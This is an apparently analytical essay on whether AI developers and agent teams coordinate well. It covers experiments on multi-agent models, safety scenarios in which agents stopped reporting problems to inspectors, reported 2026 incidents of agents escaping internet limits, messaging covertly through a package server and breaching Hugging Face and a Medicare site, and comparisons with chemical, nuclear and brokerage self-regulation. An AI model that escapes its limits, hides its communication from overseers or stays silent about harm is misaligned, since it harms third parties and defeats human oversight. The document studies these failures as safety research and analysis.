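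The teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because coordination overhead then outweighs the remaining room for improvement. Their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, so 45% is a rough guide. They tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5. Stronger models pass 45% on more tasks, so teams of agents may become less useful for today's work even if they help with harder work.

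Checking also reduced the extra work that errors created. When agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, errors created 17.2 times as much extra work as in a single agent's run, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the results. The difference in final results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 records of agents at work into 14 types. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) summarises these as faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes and poor checking of the result. Agents with identical goals could still fail in all three ways.

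The best size for a team of agents is less clear. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use rose with every added agent. Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency because it leaves out quality and speed, and because an agent that does nothing lowers the average.

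### A company of nine copies

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, built something close to the firm Dai imagined, though with a much weaker AI. Their language model, Avalon-M1, has 120 billion parameters. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, giving each a role such as data engineer. The copies talk on a message board, share files and can read each other's full working records. General Reasoning trained the model on 147 kinds of task, with time limits that rose from two hours to just over five. Every copy received the same reward, based on the team's result, so it had little to gain from outdoing the others.

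The table gives the trained model's scores on some of the tests. The last column is for a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team with up to eight specialists.

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent, more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| Professional tasks | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
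| In-depth research | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% |
| Web search | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| Software repairs | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% |

Teams of eight raised the proof score from 23.8% to 39.0%, but teams of two and four scored higher. Over 16 tests, the largest teams beat a single agent by an average of 3.6 points. Much of this gain came from extra computing rather than cooperation. On the tests where the largest teams won, giving one agent more tokens recovered about four fifths of their combined gain, and nearly all of the gain on the proofs.

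The teams had a clearer advantage in speed. The largest team took 48 minutes on a proof problem, compared with 132 for a single agent that wrote as many tokens. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times partly from assumed processing speeds. A firm that needs an answer quickly may prefer the team even if one agent would eventually do as well.

Agents with a single goal still spent time coordinating. The share of working time they spent on messages, reading each other's records and similar activities rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. If each link between two agents takes 12% of an agent's time, nine agents that all talked to each other would spend 96% of their time coordinating, while agents in a simple hierarchy would spend 21%. The measured 30% is much closer to the hierarchy's 21%. Zarov and colleagues fitted both curves to the data for all team sizes, and only the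 hierarchy's curve fitted well. Coordination can also improve the work. Teams did best with a moderate amount, which was 5% to 15% of working time in small teams and 15% to 20% in large ones.

The copies developed some of this structure during training. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's working record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The lead wrote much of the code itself and used only 6.5% of its actions for coordination, compared with 31% for the others, so it was not a typical middle manager. Fred Brooks had recommended a similar "surgical team" for human programmers, in which one person does the central work and the rest support it. The agents did not develop the hierarchy entirely on their own, because General Reasoning had chosen the chief executive's role in advance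 and penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than they were allowed.

The agents' code output grew much as a human team's does. Doubling the number of specialists increased the lines of code written by about 33%, or by 58% on tasks where many approaches can work. Gote and colleagues estimated 40% to 56% for human teams. The comparison is loose because lines of code are not the same as useful work and many of the agents' tasks had a fixed target. The estimate for agents also leaves out the chief executive, which makes growth look slower than it was.

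Other models did worse with the same set-up. With eight specialists, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small each scored lower than a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and lost an average of 2.7 and 5.2 points respectively across all the tests. These teams also consisted of copies of one model working on one task, so a common aim was not enough to make them work well together. The training seems to have mattered, though Zarov and colleagues point out that the other models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

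### Identical agents that do not trust each other

Avalon-M1 also gives a possible answer to Dai's question about how agents with the same values could coordinate badly. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies play a stag hunt. Each agent could choose a hare for a small, certain reward, or the stag for a large reward that required at least six of the eight to choose it. Agents chose the stag 98% of the time early in training but only 56% by the end, when the groups succeeded in an average of 1.5 rounds out of three instead of almost all of them.

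The agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed reward and their doubts about what the others would do, but their written reasoning did not become more selfish. Those doubts were reasonable. If each of the other seven agents has a 56% chance of choosing the stag, at least five of them will do so only about a third of the time. Van Huyck and colleagues' students had the same problem, and using copies of one model didn't prevent it.

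Free riding also persisted in some situations among agents trained on a common reward. In a game where agents could contribute to a shared fund, contributions fell from 81% of what they had to 31% midway through training, then recovered to about half. When agents could punish each other for giving too little, contributions stayed at 94% to 97%.

### Fewer reports to humans

Zarov and colleagues then tested whether the agents would behave dangerously and whether they would report a problem to anyone outside the group. In one scenario, the agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. In the third, a company wanted its engineers to sign a false safety report.

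The agents almost always refused to take the harmful action. None took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. But the agents reported less as training continued. In the takeover scenario, they raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run at the first test, after 50 training steps, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 on. In the cyberattack scenario, reporting fell from 77% of runs to none. Reporting recovered only in the safety-report scenario, where it fell from 68% of engineers to under 40% before ending at 53%, which was not significantly different from the start.

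The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this explanation. The simulated scenarios resemble the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and none alerted a human.

Employees with their own values are a check on a firm as well as a cost, which matters for Dai's argument. Bostrom's AI system has no disgruntled staff to leak its secrets, but for the same reason it may have nobody to warn the owners or a regulator. A chief executive can save on monitoring only if the agents report problems without being asked.

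### Which costs disappear?

Agents that serve the same principal should rarely lobby for promotions and budgets or argue over who keeps the profit from an improvement. Copying agents also removes much of the time spent training newcomers that Brooks described, although a new agent still has to read up on the project. None of the experiments directly compares these savings with what a human firm spends, and the savings all depend on whether the agents actually share their principal's goals.

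Garbled messages should become less common, but agents have limited memories too. Avalon-M1 could hold about 131,000 tokens in context. When an agent approached that limit, the system kept up to 33,000 of the latest tokens and replaced everything earlier with a summary of at most 12,000. The full record remained available, but reading it took time. Patel's copies that exchange thoughts directly might do better, though he also suggests that having to put ideas into a few words can be useful.

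Agents' tasks still depend on one another. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini ran sixteen agents in parallel to build a compiler and found that having more than one stopped helping when they all ran into the same bug. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic tested teams of up to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores rose with team size, but by less and less. The group that produced OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI's researchers decided which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed on insights from one group to another, so people still did part of head office's work. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is unknown how much using thousands helped.

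Agents are therefore most likely to favour larger firms where conflicting interests, rather than connected tasks, make coordination at scale difficult. A coalition's agents can take over much of its searching and paperwork, but they still represent owners who want different things. Cheaper agents help a coalition most when its members have already agreed how their work fits together and mainly need to find partners and check deliveries.

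## Does size make it harder for a developer to follow its own safety rules?

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable at the time, write many of their own safety rules. Even a simple rule takes several departments to follow. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, many of the company's safety goals require departments to coordinate.

A rule that a model must not reach the internet during a test, for example, depends on several groups. Researchers have to say which tests need isolation, engineers have to close the connections, and the security team has to watch for escapes. The product team may have filters that block dangerous actions, but someone must decide whether to use them in the test. If an outside company runs the test, it has to take the same precautions on its own machines. Anyone who notices a problem has to tell someone with the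 authority to stop the test.

Suppose a test depends on five groups, each of which does its part correctly 97% of the time. This is a weak-link task, since one group's mistake is enough to cause a failure. All five groups do their parts correctly in 86% of tests, and the chance of getting through 20 tests without a failure is only about 5%. Adding an independent monitor that catches nine in ten failures in time raises the chance of getting through all 20 safely to about 75%. The monitor helps only if someone has switched it on for the test and it doesn't fail for the same reasons the groups do.

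### How divided work hides danger signs

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how warnings get lost. She studied the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute.

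Vaughan called the general problem structural secrecy. The way an organisation divides its work keeps people from learning what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists can't easily judge evidence from other fields, and reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, which is a form of control loss. The signs of trouble with the seals had also arrived one at a time over several years, between flights on which the seals worked.

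A company can have enough evidence to act even when none of its teams does, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a serious breach during a test is 1%, and three teams each see a different sign that is five times as likely with a breach as without one. One sign raises the chance to about 5%, two raise it to 20% and three to 56%. If each team would stop the test only when it thought a breach more likely than not, none would stop it on its own evidence. Size could therefore matter because a larger company usually divides its work among more teams.

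### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices can make things worse by adding new interactions. Perrow also thought that organisations running such systems face contradictory requirements, because people on the spot need to use their judgement to handle surprises, but tight coupling requires strict central control.

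Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic. They studied organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, several people check the same thing, whoever knows most about a problem decides how to handle it, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. A carrier has more than 5,000 people on board, about as many as work at Anthropic, so a large organisation can be very reliable. But carrier crews practise the same operations over and over, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

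The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some of which involved the warning systems themselves, and concluded that Perrow's view fitted the record better, even though the absence of an accidental war seemed to favour the optimists. Both views are hard to refute, because one side can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet, and the other that an organisation that had an accident wasn't highly reliable. But they differ on what people could have done, so it is useful to ask in each case whether someone had the time and information to prevent the accident.

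### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents in these tests got around the limits on their internet access, exchanged messages through an internal server meant for software packages, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The table draws on two of OpenAI's own accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

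| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to a test whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
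| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the breach that Hugging Face announced on 16 July | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

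Structural secrecy fits the gap between May and July well. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who had to decide how serious the July outage was did not know it existed. The decision of 27 June is different because the on-call staff already knew that the agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network, and still let the test continue. The immediate failure was one of judgement, although knowing what the other team had seen in May might have changed their minds.

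OpenAI also had protections that it didn't use in these tests. It left out its public products' safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, the standard ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had concentrated it on internal coding work and some training runs. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

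Perrow's theory explains part of this. The package server was partly a safety measure, since it let agents install software without contacting the public internet directly, but the agents escaped through it. They also combined flaws that nobody had known about. However, events moved more slowly than they would in a tightly coupled system. Staff had about six weeks to respond between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face, including two weeks after the on-call decision.

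Most of what is known about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then, staff had already missed the earlier signs.

### How long it took to tell Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company took 84 days to notify the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

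Documents tabled in the Australian parliament separate the time OpenAI took to find the incident from the time it took to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. On 10 September, it emailed a public address for security tip-offs. OpenAI had a team in Australia, and the country's signals intelligence agency contacted that team six days after the email.

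The Australian government then had handover problems of its own. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked the inbox once a day, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked that afternoon whether the agency had told the institute. The agency's security chief said it had not, because his staff had been concentrating on confirming and fixing the problem.

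OpenAI's size can't explain the delay by itself, because the company had told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it found the connection. Hugging Face had already announced a breach and was investigating it, so OpenAI could quickly compare evidence with people who expected to hear more, whereas nobody in Australia was looking for the Medicare incident. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

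The company also lacked a public framework for such disclosures. In early September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September, it published a reporting framework and six incident reports. A written framework can make responsibilities clear but still allow a long delay. The Medicare case was not among the six reports, and Tom's Hardware suggests this was because the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track".

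### Mistakes between developers and outside testers

Anthropic's first reported incidents, disclosed on 30 July, began with a simpler mistake. In three cases, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), someone had mistakenly left internet access open in the outside tester's environment where the models were running. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on the environment's settings for protection and also needed a process for verifying them.

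The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

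Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Cases at Meta and Google involved an outside testing partner, as Anthropic's did. In the inequality, a mistake between a developer and its tester is part of *D*, the cost of dealing across boundaries, not *L*, the large firm's internal coordination cost. A small developer that hires outside testers because it can't afford its own would face this problem at least as often as a large one.

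Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. Testers should check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it continuously. These practices work like a fixed interface, since each side knows in advance what the other will check.

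### Separating those who run, check and audit

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposed a broader remedy in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022), which adapts a model that banks and other companies use. The people who build and run the systems form the first line and are responsible for managing the risks. Specialists in risk and compliance form the second, and they advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is an internal audit team, which checks the other two and reports to the board. Schuett argued that the model could help a company find risks that nobody is managing and help its board oversee executives.

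Clearer roles might have helped on 27 June, when on-call staff had to decide whether a colleague's test should continue. OpenAI is now writing rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the sailor on a carrier's deck, they no longer need proof of danger to stop a test.

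Each extra line of defence adds a handover. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different departments, and a board committee that oversees safety. Neither can act on a warning that stays with the on-call staff. If the second line knows only what the first line reports, both will miss the same problems, so checkers need their own access to the test records. Each group may also assume that another is handling the risk. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines of defence model had given banks a misplaced sense of security and blurred responsibility.

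A company can also move more people into safety work. In early April 2026, before any of the July disclosures, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The engineers could return only once their team had met strict criteria, and most teams had done so by early summer. A coalition would have struggled to do this because nobody could have ordered its members to stop their own projects.

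Anthropic acknowledges that the effort still missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. More staff could not prevent a failure in this area because nobody had asked them to cover it. The earliest of the three incidents happened in the month the effort began.

### Is size really the cause?

Speed of growth may explain Anthropic's record better than size. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn, faster than it could check them. If reviewers can check 100 a week and their colleagues produce 130, the backlog grows by 30 a week whatever the company's size. In April, Anthropic responded by freezing changes to these environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so some flawed environments stayed in use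 longer than they should have.

The effects of size are hard to separate from the effects of growth, because the leading developers have been both large and growing. OpenAI's staff grew more than twentyfold between its work on GPT-4 and early 2026, so many employees must be fairly new. Newcomers are less likely to know whom to warn.

Competition gives developers of any size a reason to keep going, because they lose time to rivals if they pause. OpenAI says its safety work after the incident caused significant costs and delays to its research. But it doesn't cite competition in its reports as a reason for the decisions in June and July, and Anthropic's freeze in April shows that a company can slow down voluntarily.

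Some dangers were also new to everyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught, which led the company to pause internal access to a model. Anthropic similarly says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is far smaller than either company, reported in August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which it had deliberately been given internet access. Better communication can't help with a danger that nobody has recognised. But novelty doesn't explain why OpenAI took four weeks to report an incident it had already recorded.

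Larger developers can also afford more safety staff. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so one post each for security, alignment and infrastructure would take 15. That is 7.5% of a company of 200 but 0.3% of a company of 5,000. Few small developers could search billions of past runs for problems, as OpenAI did, so a small developer with no reported incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them. The public record may therefore make large developers look worse than they are.

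OpenAI already had a monitor that could have caught the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had already moved 150 engineers to security and related work. But neither company had someone to make sure that these resources covered the tests where things went wrong. This kind of coordination failure becomes more likely as a company runs more kinds of work in more places. However, a company can run many projects with few people, particularly if AI agents do much of the work.

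Four developers are too few to show whether size made it harder for them to follow their own safety rules. All four had incidents, and their reports don't give comparable figures for how many tests each ran or how closely it checked them. Even if the two largest had clearly had the two worst records, that would happen by chance one time in six. The reports are better evidence of how particular warnings got lost, and they give developers of any size good reason to decide in advance who must hear about a warning and who can stop a test.

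## When have competing firms kept a shared safety standard?

A developer's managers can order their own staff to follow a safety rule, but not a rival's. Companies that want a common rule can try industry self-regulation, in which competing firms write their own rules and are responsible for enforcing them without the state. Firms often become interested in this after an accident at one of them has damaged the reputation of all. A good reputation is then a shared benefit, like Olson's lighthouse, and firms can free ride on it.

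American chemical makers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers have all kept shared standards for decades. Their schemes differ greatly in how they can punish a member that breaks the rules.

### Chemical makers: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people, apart from those who lived within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

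The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone by the late 1990s. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties the association could use.

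In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The data came from the toxic-release reports that American manufacturers must file with the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

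Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped non-members more, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to firms outside it.

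In the simpler models, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when each firm was compared only with itself at other times, but that test relies entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The data therefore provide no evidence that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

King and Lenox argue that membership worked as a smokescreen. Outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one, and after an accident any member could cite the programme as proof of good intentions. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, separates two versions of this problem. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, or firms may stop trying once they have joined. There is limited evidence that firms joined to hide. Dirtier firms were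 more likely to be members, but King and Lenox found that dirty firms did not rush to join after 1990 and clean ones did not leave. Many of the original members had probably joined for other reasons, since the association dates from 1872.

Later estimates, for 1988 to 2001, were meant to account for which kinds of firm join. They suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by 0.66 or 2.99 a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours, which would have given members their own reasons to use the programme's advice on accidents.

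### Did outside certification help?

From 2005, members needed certification from an outside auditor. King later wrote, citing a federal government report, that his work with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Tuck School of Business). But two evaluations of certification were less encouraging. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

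Accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could go unnoticed, but plants report emissions every year, so rarity can't explain both results. The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing, since a plant can have the programme's management system in place and still pollute more than its competitors. BSI, a company that sells the certificates, says on its *Chemical Responsible Care* page that the basic certificate verifies that a company has this system.

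The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports better results. Its members have had 24% fewer of the more serious kind of process accident since 2017, according to its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026). But these figures cover only members, so they can't show whether non-members improved just as much.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The power companies that ran reactors responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. They had realised that what any one of them did affected all the others, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Joseph Rees named his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this idea, and he presents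 the institute as a surprising success.

INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other power companies. The team watches how people work, gives the plant a numerical grade and reports to its chief executive. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the chief executives' involvement among the main reasons it works. The reports are confidential, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank but prevents the public from judging the plants.

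A bad grade from INPO can raise what a plant pays the industry's shared insurance company, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In INPO's first 15 years, bad grades also led some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. INPO can also take a complaint to a company's board. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, before a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

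INPO had no legal authority over its members, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) points out, but the NRC licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two kinds of pressure can combine. The NRC closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a harsh report on its management, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

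### What explains the nuclear record?

The journalist Francisco Camacho writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that every American power company with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and they later ran more than 90% of the time, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time measures reliability rather than safety, but the two overlap because faults can force a reactor to shut down.

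Accidents are too rare to show by themselves how much safer the plants became. American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 450 years before Three Mile Island and have run for roughly 4,700 since. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 9% chance of falling in the earlier period. Even that 9% figure overstates the evidence for an improvement, because the earlier period is defined as ending with the accident.

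In one near miss, in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both been inspecting the plant for years.

If the plants did become safer, INPO may deserve only part of the credit. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add that fewer companies were involved than in the chemical industry and that regulation limited competition between them. A power company with a local monopoly loses no customers to a neighbour that spends less on safety. Plants also had a financial reason to follow INPO's advice, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate.

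Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators also owe extra insurance premiums after a major accident at any plant, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance for AI. Each therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected, even if it doubts that an accident elsewhere would hurt its reputation.

The current chair of the NRC, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He credits INPO with today's high level of safety, but he has also used the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees, arguing in comments to the NRC that independent inspections protect the public best and opposing the replacement of engineering inspections with the plants' own assessments. If the NRC cuts inspections, it may also weaken the threat that helps get plants to follow INPO's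 advice.

INPO also depends on new companies choosing to join. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Most of the companies exploring new reactors have never built one, and some see INPO as more red tape. As with the landowners on Anarchia, a company that stays outside the group can still harm the members if it has an accident.

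### Brokers: a club backed by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) relies on the state much more directly. It is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and punishes violations. A 1938 law allowed brokers' associations to do this, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. FINRA took over the work in 2007 and now oversees more than 3,000 firms.

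The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts them out of business, whereas a chemical company expelled from its trade association would have kept its plants and customers. FINRA can also fine or suspend members and ban individuals from the industry. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, which gives brokers some protection if larger rivals try to use the rules against them.

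These powers have not prevented misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA also regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but did not uncover the fraud in his investment business, which came to light in 2008.

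None of this shows how brokers would behave without FINRA, and no similar group of American brokers exists outside it for comparison. FINRA is better evidence that thousands of competitors can share enforceable rules than that those rules work well. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies are using FINRA as the model for that body.

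### Does the number of rivals matter?

These industries differ in much more than the number of firms, so economists have used laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of that number. In a typical experiment, each participant plays a firm and decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises. The group earns the most when everyone limits output, but each participant could earn more by producing extra while the others hold back.

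Suppose the price is 120 minus total output and production costs nothing. The table shows what one firm earns per round.

| Firms | All keep the agreement | It cheats while the others keep to it | The agreement has collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,406 | 576 |
| 5 | 720 | 1,296 | 400 |

A firm in a pair gains 225 by cheating once, then loses 200 in every round after the agreement collapses. A firm in a group of four gains 506, then loses 324 a round. Cheating is more tempting in the larger group, but in every row of the table a firm loses more in two rounds without an agreement than it gained by cheating. Participants who expected many more rounds should therefore be able to keep an agreement at any of these group sizes.

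Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. Some pairs colluded by holding output down. Groups of three produced about as much as firms would if each acted only in its own interest. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced so much that the price fell almost to the cost of production.

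More time did little to help the larger groups cooperate. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to cooperate, but no group of four did so permanently. A meta-analysis by Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) found that cooperation declined steadily from two firms to three and from three to four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites work by Fonseca and colleagues in which collusion also declined as the number of firms rose from four to six.

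Uncertainty about the other firms probably explains part of this. When only two firms are involved and output rises, each knows who is responsible and can respond to that rival alone. In a larger group, retaliation also hurts the firms that kept the agreement, and they may retaliate in turn. Each firm also has to trust more firms, as in the experiments on weak-link tasks.

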